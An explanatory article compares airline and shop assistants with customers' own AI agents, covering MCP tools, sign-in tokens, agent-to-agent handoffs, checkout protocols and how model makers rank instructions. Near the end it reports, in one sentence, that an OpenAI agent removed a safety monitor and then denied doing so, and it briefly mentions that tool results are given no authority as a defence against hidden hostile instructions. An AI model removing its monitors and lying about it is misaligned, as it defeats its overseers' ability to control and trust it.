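# Company-hosted AI assistants and customers' own agents: who controls the interface, the context and the settings

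## What is the difference between a company's assistant and a customer's own agent?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps. It looks things up, works out what to do next and acts in other systems, such as a shop's checkout or an airline's booking system. Companies now serve customers through agents, and can do so in two ways.

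A company-hosted assistant is an AI that a company runs inside its own service to act for its customers there. The help window in an airline's app is a typical example. A customer's own agent is an AI that the customer chooses and uses with different companies. It is usually supplied and hosted by another firm, called the agent provider, such as OpenAI, Meta or Perplexity.

A company's assistant and a customer's own agent differ in who controls the interface, the context and the settings. They can look much alike on a screen, because in both cases the customer types a request in ordinary words and the software carries it out.

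- The interface is what the customer sees and acts through, including the order of the options, the advertising and the confirmation steps.
- The context is the information the AI has when it acts, such as the conversation, stored memories, account records and connected files.
- The settings are everything that fixes how the AI behaves: which model it uses, its standing instructions, its permissions, its tone and its defaults.

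### One cancelled flight, rebooked twice

Suppose an airline cancels a customer's evening flight, and she has to be at a meeting in another city at ten the next morning.

She could open the airline's app and ask its assistant for another flight. Because she has logged in, the assistant already has her booking, the fare she paid and her loyalty status. It also has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the airline or its contractor wrote in advance. One instruction might be to offer the airline's own flights first and to bring up refunds only if a customer asks. The assistant searches the airline's seats and shows two flights as buttons. She taps the 7 a.m. departure, and the booking system issues a new ticket. This takes a minute or two, but she doesn't find out whether a rival had a seat that evening, and the assistant can't take the meeting into account unless she mentions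 it.

Malaysia Airlines launched a company-hosted assistant called Mavis, which handles travel queries and booking tasks on the web, in the app and by email, according to *March 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the flight-data company OAG. Mavis runs on a platform from another firm, Ada. So "company-hosted" describes whose service the assistant works in, whether or not that company built it.

An airline can also change a customer's booking without asking. American Airlines has software called AURA that predicts which passengers will miss a connection and moves them to another flight beforehand. Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, describes two passengers who complained about it that August. Their connecting flights were running late too, so the predictions were wrong, and one of the two spent part of a long wait on the tarmac phoning the airline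 to get her original booking back. American says the technology has cut customers' average delay to their final destination by 25 percent since 2023. AURA isn't a chat assistant, but it is a clear example of a company choosing the default. That default may well help most passengers, but those it fails have to undo the change themselves.

The customer could also handle the same cancellation through her own agent. She has connected her email and calendar to it, so it finds the cancellation notice and her ten o'clock meeting without her typing them in. Tools are functions that a company publishes for AIs to call, and many agents find and call them through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent calls one of the airline's tools to fetch the booking and another to search for replacements. It discards every flight that lands after nine and may run the same search with a second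 airline. It lists the remaining flights in the agent provider's app, so she never sees the airline's own screens. She approves one, the agent calls a rebooking tool, and the airline issues the ticket.

For now, the customer's agent could apparently get as far as the shortlist, but she would have to change the ticket herself. Anthropic's *Turkish Airlines* page, an entry in the directory of services that customers can connect to its Claude models, lists eight tools, which cover flight status (two of them), outbound and inbound flight searches, city guides, promotions, booking details and baggage allowance. The entry's tagline advertises that customers can "manage bookings", but judging by their names, the tools only look up information. PromptArmor's *Turkish Airlines Connector Risk*, a security vendor's profile of the same connection, lists its permission as "Read". Even so, Turkish Airlines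 reported €15 million in bookings through MCP between July and late 2025, according to Travel Extra's *Turkish Airlines reports €15m in MCP-driven bookings as ChatGPT referral traffic booms* (2025).

Other airlines have different policies. Falconer (2026) reported in *Southwest Airlines launches ChatGPT plugin* that Southwest launched a plugin in October 2026 that lets travellers find and shop for its flights inside ChatGPT. A month later, United became the first US airline to ban customers' agents from booking tickets, according to Vasile (2026) in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*. The customer in the example can therefore use only the airline's own channels to book with United.

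### Who controls what

Four parties can be involved in the rebooking. The customer, the company and the model maker, which trained the underlying language model, are involved whether the customer uses the company's assistant or her own agent. The agent provider is involved only when she uses her own agent. One firm can fill two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is both agent provider and model maker for dots, the personal agents it launched in September 2026.

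When the customer switches from the airline's assistant to her own agent, control of the interface passes from the airline to the agent provider. The provider's software now puts the 7 a.m. flight above the 8 a.m. one, and the provider decides how many times she must confirm.

No single party has all the context. PYMNTS's *Northeast Blizzard Puts Agentic Travel Back in Spotlight*, a trade-press article, describes how it is usually split: the airline holds loyalty status, the hotel holds preferences, a corporate travel manager holds the expense policy, and a payment firm holds the card credentials. The customer's own agent can gather more of this in one place than the airline's assistant can. But it will probably lack some of what the airline has on file, such as how full the later flights are or how the airline treats passengers with the customer's status, unless the airline provides that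 information through a tool.

The airline controls its assistant's settings by writing the standing instructions. For a customer's own agent, the provider writes the underlying instructions and the customer adds preferences and permissions. The airline still has considerable influence because it decides which tools exist and what they return. For example, the agent can't recommend a seat that the airline's search tool leaves out. Using her own agent therefore gives the customer some control, but the agent provider also gets some and the airline keeps the rest.

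### "Bowling-shoe" and "bring-your-own" agents

The best-known classification of these arrangements comes from *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 book chapter by Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning, Andrey Fradkin and John Horton, which sorts agents by two questions. The title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who explained the shape of firms and markets by the cost of using markets. The five economists expect agents to reduce that cost sharply.

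One difference is ownership, meaning who has custody of the agent during a transaction. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform that hosts the transaction. A platform is a company whose service connects many customers with many sellers or other users, and which sets the rules for all of them. The name refers to the rented shoes at a bowling alley, which LaMontagne describes in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* as convenient, ready to go and made for the place they stay in. A "bring-your-own" agent arrives with the customer. One example is an agent running on an Anthropic model that shops at both Walmart and Amazon. It carries the customer's instructions and data from site to site, and neither shop sees or dictates its programming.

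The other question is how broad the agent's work is. "Horizontal" agents are generalists that work across many tasks and markets, and "vertical" agents specialise in one field, such as tax or travel, or even in one platform's procedures. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four kinds of agent. These are the main advantages and drawbacks that Shahidi and colleagues list for each.

| | Generalist (horizontal) | Specialist (vertical) |
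|---|---|---|
| Customer brings it | For: works across markets, compares platforms, follows the customer's preferences, protects privacy. Against: platforms may slow or degrade its access; weaker data and tools; the customer bears set-up, subscription or computing costs. | For: performs better in its field than a generalist, and still works with competing platforms there. Against: no privileged access; must keep up with each platform's policies; little use outside the field. |
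| Platform supplies it | For: little effort for the customer; fast and reliable; access to the platform's own features. Against: hard to take elsewhere; may favour the platform's offers; lock-in; hard to inspect. | For: best performance on that platform and the richest functions. Against: strongest steering and lock-in; hardest of all to inspect; discourages switching to other platforms. |

Steering means influencing a customer's choice in the interest of whoever runs the AI. Lock-in means a customer has difficulty leaving a service because she can't take her data, habits or connections with her. In the flight example, the airline's assistant belongs in the bottom right cell and the customer's own agent in the top left.

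Shahidi and colleagues reason from economic theory and ran no experiment, so the entries are predictions, and some look less certain than others. The claim that a bring-your-own agent follows the customer's preferences more closely, which they hedge as "perfect (or at least better)" alignment, depends on how the agent's provider earns money. Elsewhere in the chapter, they expect some agents to be free and carry advertising, or to come bundled with phones and delivery services. A provider that relies on advertising also has a reason to steer the customer. The drawbacks of platform agents are better supported, since a platform that supplies the agent and also profits from the sale has an obvious motive to favour its own offers.

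According to the author note, Fradkin was working for Amazon when the chapter appeared, and the views are the authors' alone. Amazon has a large stake in the matter because it runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus. It is hard to see any effect of this connection on the analysis, since the table lists steering and lock-in, the problems a critic of Amazon would raise, as drawbacks of the kind of agent Amazon supplies.

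In practice, an agent's place in the table also depends on the transaction, so the question of who "owns" it has a useful answer only for a specific transaction. OAG describes a booking service that Sabre, PayPal and the trip-planning firm MindTrip set out to build, in which a traveller plans, books and pays in one chat, with flights from more than 420 airlines. For each airline, this is an outside agent that arrives with the customer, but to the customer it may look more like a bowling-shoe agent, because the firms that supply the chat also handle the sale.

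### "Assistant agents" and "service agents"

A second pair of terms comes from *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, whose parent company also supplies AI assistants. The paper describes a hypothetical economy in which every consumer has an "assistant agent", which passes her preferences and personal information to businesses, and every business has "service agents" to deal with consumers and other businesses.

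The terms can be confusing because companies commonly call the AI in their own apps an assistant, whereas Rothschild and colleagues use that word for the AI on the consumer's side. They call the airline's assistant a service agent and the customer's own agent an assistant agent. Shahidi and colleagues use the same two terms in a footnote, so the vocabularies roughly match, in that bring-your-own agents are assistant agents and bowling-shoe agents are mostly service agents.

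The two classifications mostly agree, but they use different criteria. Shahidi and colleagues classify an agent by who supplies it, and Rothschild and colleagues by whom it represents. Romie, the travel company Expedia's chat tool, is harder to classify. Expedia supplies it, and Rothschild and colleagues count it as a service agent confined to a single company. But Romie builds itineraries partly from the customer's own emails and group chats, and gathering a traveller's wishes from private messages is the sort of work Rothschild and colleagues assign to an assistant agent.

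A third way to rebook the flight is through both agents. The customer's agent could give the airline's agent her request in plain language (arrive before nine, on another airline if necessary, with no overnight stop), and the two could agree on a booking. Rothschild and colleagues think this would work better than today's methods. In 2025, many general-purpose agents clicked through websites as a person would, so they could request only what the sites' forms allowed. Rothschild and colleagues leave open whether any customer's agent will be allowed to talk to any company's agent, or only to those inside one firm's "walled garden".

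### Three meanings of "user-owned"

In her account of the chapter, LaMontagne writes of a bring-your-own agent, "You own it, configure it". Owning and configuring an agent goes well beyond custody during a transaction. The term "bring-your-own agent" is used for three different arrangements.

In the most common arrangement, a provider hosts the customer's agent. OpenAI's dots, for example, run on cloud computers, use the company's GPT-6 Astra model and can connect to thousands of apps, according to Kanchwala's launch report, *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television the customer recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves. The customer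 decides whether to use the agent, what to connect to it and which actions to allow, while OpenAI supplies the computer, the model and the underlying instructions.

In another arrangement, the agent runs partly on the customer's device. Her phone or laptop might read her calendar and operate a browser where she is already logged in to the airline, while a model on the provider's servers does the harder reasoning. How much control this gives her depends on what stays on the device. If the device reads the calendar and then sends all of it to the server, the provider learns as much as if it hosted everything.

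The customer can also run the agent herself. She downloads a model whose maker has published its weights (the numbers that training produces), installs agent software and runs both on a machine she controls. No agent provider sees her context or alters her settings, but the airline still sees each request her agent sends, and she has to handle set-up, security and updates. This comes closest to ownership in the ordinary sense, though her model is a copy of one that another firm trained, usually under that firm's licence.

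Very few customers own the model in any of the three. Shahidi and colleagues assume that few consumers will create their own models, so firms will have to supply them, and note that training a model from scratch has a high fixed cost. The customer "brings" her choice of supplier and whatever data, preferences and permissions she has given it.

People have had this sort of half-ownership of their browsers for decades. Web standards have long called a browser a "user agent" because it fetches and displays pages on a person's behalf, and Rothschild and colleagues compare assistant agents to browsers and service agents to websites. Most people take one browser from site to site, and websites generally let it in. That is already changing for some browsers with built-in AI. Schlappig (2026), *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes United's new contract terms,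 which count an AI-enabled browser that acts even semi-autonomously as a banned agent, even if the passenger supervises and approves what it does.

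## How does a customer's agent reach a company, and who controls what the customer sees?

United's ban has to cover browsers because an agent can open a company's ordinary website and click through it, even if the company has built nothing for agents. An agent can also call tools the company has published, show a panel the company has designed, or talk to the company's own assistant. The company's control over what the customer sees differs with each route. In the table, "provider" means the agent provider.

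| | Published tools | Ordinary website | Company's panel | Company's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Company orders the results it returns; the agent can reorder them | Company orders the page; the agent picks from it | Company, inside the panel; provider decides whose panel opens | Company's assistant picks the offers; the agent can filter them |
| Branding | Provider | Company, if the customer looks at the page | Company, within the provider's design rules | Provider |
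| Advertising | Provider, though the company may slip promotions into results | Company places the ads; the agent may skip them | Provider sets the rules | Company can promote offers; the agent can drop them |
| Wording | Provider's model | Company on the page, provider's model in any summary | Company in the panel, provider's model around it | Company's assistant writes to the agent, which writes to the customer |
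| Final confirmation | Provider's app, plus any question the company adds | Company's checkout page, though the agent may press the button | Company or provider, depending on the checkout | Provider's app, plus any step the company requires |
| What the company can withhold | Tools, data and permissions | Pages and accounts, if it recognises the agent | Tools, data and features | Almost anything, including how it chose |

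One purchase can mix several of these. A customer might get search results through a tool, choose from a panel and pay on the shop's website.

### Calling the company's tools

MCP has become the usual way to call tools. Its software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems download the same kits repeatedly, so the figure reflects how much developers are building, not how many customers use the results.

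In the example of the cancelled flight, the customer's agent would start by requesting a list of tools from the airline's server. According to *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, each tool in the list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that sets out the inputs the tool accepts. The agent's model uses the descriptions to pick a tool. The airline writes the descriptions, and it can give different callers different lists. An agent with permission only to read bookings might receive a list that omits the tool for changing them.

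Anyone may be able to search for flights, but the airline will want proof that the agent may see this customer's booking. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how she signs in and gives consent:

1. The agent asks for the booking without any credentials. The airline's server refuses, and its reply names the permission needed and points to the place to sign in.
2. The agent's app opens the sign-in page in a browser, where the customer logs in and approves the permission.
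3. The sign-in service gives the app an access token, a string of characters that stands for her approval. The app attaches it to every later request.
4. If the agent then tries to change the booking with a token that covers only reading, the server refuses again and names the extra permission. She has to approve that too.

This is a form of delegation in which the customer authorises an agent to use rights she already has in her account. She types her password on the sign-in page, not in the chat, so the agent provider doesn't need to learn it. The token works only with the server it was issued for. The airline decides which permissions exist, and the sign-in service controls whether the agent can renew its access without a new login.

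Once the agent has the token, it can make calls like this one for the cancelled flight. The tool and the flights are invented, and the format is MCP's, slightly shortened.

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_flights",
    "arguments": {
      "from": "Manchester",
      "to": "London",
      "arrive_before": "09:00"
    }
  }
}
```

The airline's server might return this:

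```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "structuredContent": [
    { "flight": "XA 220", "departs": "08:00", "arrives": "08:55", "seats_left": 2 },
    { "flight": "XA 218", "departs": "07:00", "arrives": "07:55", "seats_left": 31 }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

The customer normally sees none of this. The airline listed the 8 a.m. flight first, but the agent may well put the 7 a.m. one on top because it leaves her more time before the meeting. The agent's model also writes the sentence she reads, which appears in the provider's app and typeface. The airline still chooses what data to return, and a field such as "seats_left" could hurry her just as a red banner on a website would.

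Shopping takes several calls, but the July 2026 version of MCP has no session connecting one call to the next. To keep a basket between calls, a shop gives it an identifier, which the model includes in every later call. Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing the change, argued that this often works better than a hidden session because the model can see the identifier and reason about it. The shop still stores the basket and decides when it expires.

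The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. How often the customer has to confirm something therefore depends mostly on the provider's app. Apps can consider the labels that companies put on their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but they must not trust those labels unless they trust the server. The company can add a confirmation by answering a call with a question, which the app shows the customer before retrying the call. Since the July version of the specification, a server may do this only while it is working on a request from the customer or her agent, so a shop can't use these prompts to interrupt her with an offer.

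### Operating the ordinary website

If the airline has published no tool for changing a booking, the agent can make the change on the website. It opens the page in a browser, reads it, and clicks, scrolls and types until it reaches the last step. Then it either stops for the customer's approval or confirms the change itself. Perplexity's Comet browser has such an agent built in.

On this route the company designs everything on the page, including the order of flights, the adverts and the "are you sure?" box, but the customer may be looking at her agent's summary instead. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, argue that agents will therefore let customers bypass the advertising that large platforms depend on. That seems right for a banner meant to catch a person's eye. It is less clear for a sponsored result, because the agent's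 model still reads it and might choose it, and the customer might never learn that someone paid for its position.

Lin and colleagues also explain why a company can't keep these agents out simply by publishing no tools. Google, X and Reddit have put steep charges on their APIs, the interfaces through which other firms' software requests data. These charges hold back agents that depend on APIs but do little against agents that use the same buttons as a person, which Lin and colleagues expect sites to find much harder to detect. They argue from incentives in a position paper and don't measure how often sites recognise agents in practice. Sites that want agents out generally try to tell software from people, some developers make their agents harder to distinguish, and each side adjusts to the other. A company that recognises an agent can block it from the page or suspend the customer's account.

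### Showing the company's own panel

A chat can show a couple of flights as a list, but a list of forty is tiresome to use. The customer may want to sort the flights, or see where her seat is, without typing a new request each time. MCP Apps, an extension to MCP, is meant for this. It launched on 26 January 2026 as the standard's first official extension, with support from Claude, ChatGPT and two tools for programmers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

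The airline attaches a small web page, such as a seat map, to one of its tools. When the agent calls the tool, the provider's app fetches the page and shows it in a sandboxed frame, an isolated part of the window with limited permissions. The tool's result fills in the seats. If the customer clicks seat 14C, the page sends a message to the app, which can pass it to the airline as a tool call. The app can inspect the page before showing it, log the messages and ask for the customer's approval before a click takes effect.

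Panels give the company back some of the control over presentation that it loses when an agent only reads its data. The airline again chooses the order, the pictures and the button labels. A panel can also, in the words of Model Context Protocol, "quietly update the model's context", for example by recording that the customer picked a particular option. This saves her from repeating herself, but it also lets a company pass the model information that she may not see.

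How much of the window the company controls depends on the provider. Under OpenAI's *UI guidelines* for ChatGPT, companies may put their brand colours on buttons and badges but may not recolour the text or use their own fonts, even in full-screen panels. They may not put their logo in a response either, because ChatGPT adds the logo and the name itself. A small card gets at most two main buttons, and a row of options should have three to eight items. After the panel, ChatGPT's model writes a short follow-up suggesting what to do next. If an airline's panel lists its own 7 a.m. flight first, ChatGPT could still suggest checking the train in the text below.

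Model Context Protocol's *Design guidelines* advise against putting anything in a panel that looks like the app's own permission dialogs, chat messages or text box. This protects the customer's confirmation, because she might otherwise think she was answering the provider's question when she was answering the shop's.

OpenAI calls the packages that companies submit to ChatGPT "plugins". OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban advertising in plugins and any tool description that instructs the model to choose one company's plugin over another's. A company can't charge customers extra for coming through ChatGPT, or give them a worse version of a feature there than on its own website. For now, companies may sell only physical goods through plugins, which, taken literally, would rule out plane tickets.

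These rules apply to the companies and don't limit OpenAI's own advertising. OpenAI also decides which plugins it lists and which ones ChatGPT suggests unprompted. It says that useful, well-liked plugins may get better placement. So a company controls much of what is inside its panel, but OpenAI has more say over whether the customer sees the panel.

Whether the shop or OpenAI shows the final confirmation depends on how the customer pays. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* describes three arrangements. The recommended one sends the customer to the shop's website, where the shop handles everything from the price to refunds. If the shop already has her card on file, its panel can list her saved cards and let her confirm without leaving ChatGPT. A few marketplaces are testing a third arrangement, a ChatGPT payment sheet, in which OpenAI's window shows the total and takes the payment details.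 OpenAI's plugin guidelines differ slightly from the reference, because they still describe the shop's external checkout as required, rather than recommended, for everyone outside the test.

### Talking to the company's assistant

The customer's agent can also hand the whole problem to the airline's assistant. The main open standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A). According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey written mostly by Microsoft staff, an agent uses MCP to call a particular function and A2A to ask another agent to do a piece of work.

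The airline's assistant would publish an "agent card", a description of what it can do and how to reach it. The customer's agent reads the card and sends a task, such as getting a passenger to London before nine. The assistant can send progress updates while it works, or pass the case to a member of staff. It then returns a result, perhaps an offer of a seat on the 7 a.m. flight with a meal voucher, and the customer's agent decides how to present it.

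Neither agent has to reveal its plans, tools or instructions to the other. This suits the airline, which can change its systems or protect its commercial rules without telling anyone, but it also lets the airline withhold more than on any other route. A search tool gives the customer's agent a list of flights to compare, whereas the airline's assistant might return a single offer without explaining why it chose that one. Xiong and colleagues accept that this secrecy makes it harder to check an agent's work or decide who is liable when something goes wrong, and they expect real deployments to need fuller records than A2A alone provides.

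The customer receives the airline's offer through her agent. The airline's assistant might write "no flights this evening", referring only to that airline's flights, and her agent might relay this as if it applied to every airline. She would then be misinformed even though neither program had malfunctioned.

### How an agent can prove who sent it

A company that wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to be able to tell them apart. Programs usually send a name with each request, and MCP requests, for instance, include the name and version of the agent's software. But any program can send any name, so the name is weak evidence of which agent sent the request.

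Signatures are much harder to fake. The agent provider creates a pair of mathematically linked long numbers, called keys, and keeps one secret and publishes the other. For each request, its software uses the secret key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the web address and the time, and sends the signature with the request. The site uses the published key to check that the signature matches the request. The check fails if the signature was made without the secret key or if anyone altered the signed parts on the way. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, gives sites and agents a common format for this.

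ChatGPT's shopping system uses several such checks. Each request it sends to a shop carries a timestamp and a signature of the request's contents, according to OpenAI's documentation. The timestamp helps the shop reject an old request that someone has copied and sent again. OpenAI also publishes the ranges of internet addresses that its requests come from, so a shop can block requests from any other address. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* requires shops to sign the order updates they send back to ChatGPT. They sign with a secret that both sides hold, which is simpler than using a pair of keys but works only between firms that already have an arrangement.

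A valid signature shows which firm's software sent the request, but not whether the customer agreed to anything. The access token shows her agreement, but neither shows that the agent understood her. Signing makes it easy for a site to identify and admit the agent, but also easy to block it, which is a drawback for the agent provider.

### How the shopping protocols divide a sale

Completing a sale is harder than searching for products because the shop and the agent provider need to agree in advance on who works out the tax, charges the card, delivers the goods and handles returns. Two open standards set out this division of work: the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments firm Stripe, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google announced in January 2026 with several large retailers. In both, the shop remains the seller of record, meaning that it legally makes the sale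 and is responsible for tax, delivery and refunds.

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, ChatGPT sends the shop a list of the items the customer wants, and the shop replies with prices, tax, delivery options and a total. ChatGPT displays these, and the customer chooses a delivery date and payment method, then clicks "Buy" to complete the sale. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* requires a shop to run five endpoints (addresses on its servers that accept requests) to take orders this way. OpenAI passes on a limited payment authorisation, which in one of its samples covers a single purchase of up to $50 at a named shop and then expires. The shop charges the customer through its own payment processor, so OpenAI isn't the seller.

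As the seller of record, the shop controls the price, the stock and the order, but not its place in the results. OpenAI launched the protocol in September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI said ChatGPT ranked shops that sold the same product on factors including availability, price, quality and whether the shop had enabled Instant Checkout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). A shop without Instant Checkout could therefore rank below an otherwise similar shop that had enabled it.

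Instant Checkout has since become a much smaller part of ChatGPT. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that it began with Etsy sellers in the United States, and that Shopify merchants and multi-item baskets were due to follow. In March 2026, OpenAI conceded that the first version lacked flexibility and announced in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* that merchants could use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Instant Checkout continues as a test with selected marketplaces.

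OpenAI is testing a way to pass customers from ChatGPT's product search, which OpenAI controls, to a shop's plugin, where the shop controls the sale. The customer searches in ChatGPT and sees an "Open" button beside each seller. If the seller has a suitable plugin, the button opens the seller's own checkout panel inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Product checkout conversion spec*, ChatGPT passes the panel the product description from that seller's feed, and does not write its own or use another shop's. The seller then looks up the current price and stock in its own catalogue.

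Google's protocol covers the same steps, from finding a product to support after the sale, and can work alongside MCP and A2A. Walmart, one of the retailers that helped to develop it, agreed to sell through Google's Gemini assistant. Even someone who only asks how to get a wine stain out of a rug may see links to cleaning products from Walmart, because Gemini assesses whether the user is likely to buy, Fortune (2026) reported. Walmart also chose which products to offer through Gemini, and at first left out fresh food, frozen food and anything from the outside sellers on its marketplace.

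### What happened when Walmart sold inside ChatGPT

Walmart (2025) announced a deal with OpenAI that October to sell products through ChatGPT. Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, predicted that AI would replace the search bar and the long list of results. From November, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout.

Customers bought Walmart products inside ChatGPT at a third of the rate that they did when they clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of product and design, gave WIRED the figure in March 2026 and called the experience "unsatisfying". PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* describes it as one of the first hard numbers from a major retailer on selling through AI.

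The gap is striking, but it didn't come from a controlled experiment. Judging by the WIRED passage quoted in Briefly's *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal*, Walmart compared products it sold directly inside ChatGPT with products that required a click to its own site. The two groups may have contained different goods. People who click through to a shop may also be more inclined to buy already, and if Walmart counted only those people for the products that required a click, that would explain part of the gap. We also can't tell from a ratio whether the rates were three percent and one percent or a tenth of that. Walmart also has its own reasons to prefer a checkout it controls.

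Instant Checkout made people buy each item separately, and Danker attributed the result to their fear of receiving five boxes when they wanted one. If he is right, the test is better evidence about checkouts without a basket than about buying through an agent in general. OpenAI had planned to add baskets, and a version with them might have done better.

Walmart ended its pilot of OpenAI's checkout, put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, and planned to do the same in Gemini, according to The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. Customers now log in to Walmart from within ChatGPT, use one basket across Walmart's app, its website and the chat, and pay through Walmart's system with their loyalty benefits applied. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), Danker said the aim was to give people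 the same Walmart experience wherever they start. The cosmetics chain Sephora took a similar approach with a ChatGPT app that includes its loyalty programme and personal recommendations, and planned to add a checkout later.

Other companies' figures don't show whether customers buy more readily in an outside assistant or on a company's own site. Turkish Airlines' €15 million in bookings through MCP is a total with no comparison figure, and some of those customers would presumably have booked on the airline's website anyway.

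Sparky's move into ChatGPT makes it harder to distinguish a company-hosted assistant from a customer's own agent. A customer who asks ChatGPT for a tent is using an assistant she chose. When she opens Walmart's app there, she is using Sparky, which Walmart runs, in a window that OpenAI controls. The two assistants have separate instructions, all written by someone other than her.

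## Who writes the instructions, and what can the customer change?

What the customer wants may conflict with the instructions that Walmart and OpenAI give their assistants, or with the general rules that developers train into their models. Each model therefore needs a way to decide which to follow.

Model makers rank instructions by who wrote them. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic publishes its ranking in Claude's constitution. In both, the model maker's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the customer's requests. Whatever a tool returns counts as information, and the model has no duty to obey instructions it finds there.

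### How a model ranks its instructions

OpenAI's models receive a conversation as a series of messages, each with a label for its source. The application attaches the labels, so a customer can't move her request up the ranking by typing that she works for the airline. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) set out these levels, from highest to lowest:

1. **Root:** fixed rules in the Spec itself, which no message can override.
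2. **System:** rules from OpenAI that can vary, for example with the product or the user's age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from the business that builds on the model.
4. **User:** the customer's requests.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that give way even to a hint. A user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask for swearing.
6. **No authority:** tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

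The model is supposed to follow all its instructions except any that conflict with a higher-ranked one or are replaced by a later message of the same rank. Ranking tool results lowest is also a defence against hostile instructions hidden in web pages and emails.

In the Spec, OpenAI uses "system" only for its own messages, so what is usually called an airline's system prompt is a developer message.

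Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". However, the instruction to limit and disclose side effects, such as spending money or deleting files, moved from a root rule to a user-level default. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. It may matter more in a company's assistant, because the spec, at least as written, also lets a business override user-level defaults.

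Anthropic names three "principals" whose instructions Claude has to weigh: Anthropic itself, the "operators" (such as an airline) that build products on its models, and the end users. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should generally follow an odd or restrictive instruction from an operator if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. The order of priority is much like OpenAI's. The main difference is that Anthropic relies more than OpenAI on the model's character and judgement and less on rules. Mowshowitz thinks the latest Spec has, if anything, widened that gap.

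Both documents describe the firms' aims for their models. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic also warns that Claude might not always live up to its constitution.

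### What a business cannot switch off

Both rankings give businesses a lot of latitude. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a shop called Acme has told its agent not to bring up other shops and to steer customers towards Acme's products. If a user asks whether it can sell her a competitor's product, the agent should say no and offer to describe Acme's similar ones. In another example, a maths tutor keeps giving hints after a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem.

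OpenAI justifies this latitude by saying it trusts that businesses which restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. This argument is fairly convincing when a customer is choosing a shop, but much less so when an airline has just cancelled a passenger's flight, because the airline already has her money and she can't ask a rival to refund it.

Some protections apply whatever the business writes. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, an operator may narrow what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Claude should always:

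- tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere;
- point them to emergency services or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk;
- avoid deceiving them into thinking they are talking to a person, and avoid manipulating them, for instance with false urgency;
- refuse to take part in illegal action against them, such as unauthorised data collection or breaches of consumer law;
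- refuse to demean them in ways they wouldn't want.

OpenAI puts its equivalents, which it calls "hard rules", at the root and system levels. They include bans on helping with severe harm and on breaking the law. The 2025 version also barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or any other model maker. For example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. The revenue rule doesn't stop a shop from having its assistant promote the shop's goods. Experiments on sponsored instructions test how far models follow such orders.

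A few of OpenAI's commitments cover only its own consumer products. In ChatGPT, it promises to provide easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, to be open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and not to let personalisation override anything above the guideline level. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. A customer could therefore have more protection in ChatGPT than in an airline's assistant that runs on the same model.

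### The voucher and the refund

Suppose the customer with the cancelled flight decides to take a train to her meeting and wants her fare back. The airline would rather keep the money, so it wants its assistant to offer a voucher first. Its system prompt might include these lines:

```text
Help customers with XA Airlines bookings only.
If XA has cancelled a flight, offer a travel voucher before a refund.
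Reply in English or French.
Pass medical questions to a member of staff.
```

The customer opens the airline's app and asks for a refund of her £100 fare. The airline has instructed the assistant to offer a voucher before a refund. The model maker has no rule against this, so the instruction outranks her request, and the assistant offers her a £120 voucher. She turns it down. The instruction covers only the order of the offers, so nothing in the prompt now prevents a refund, and she gets her money if she persists.

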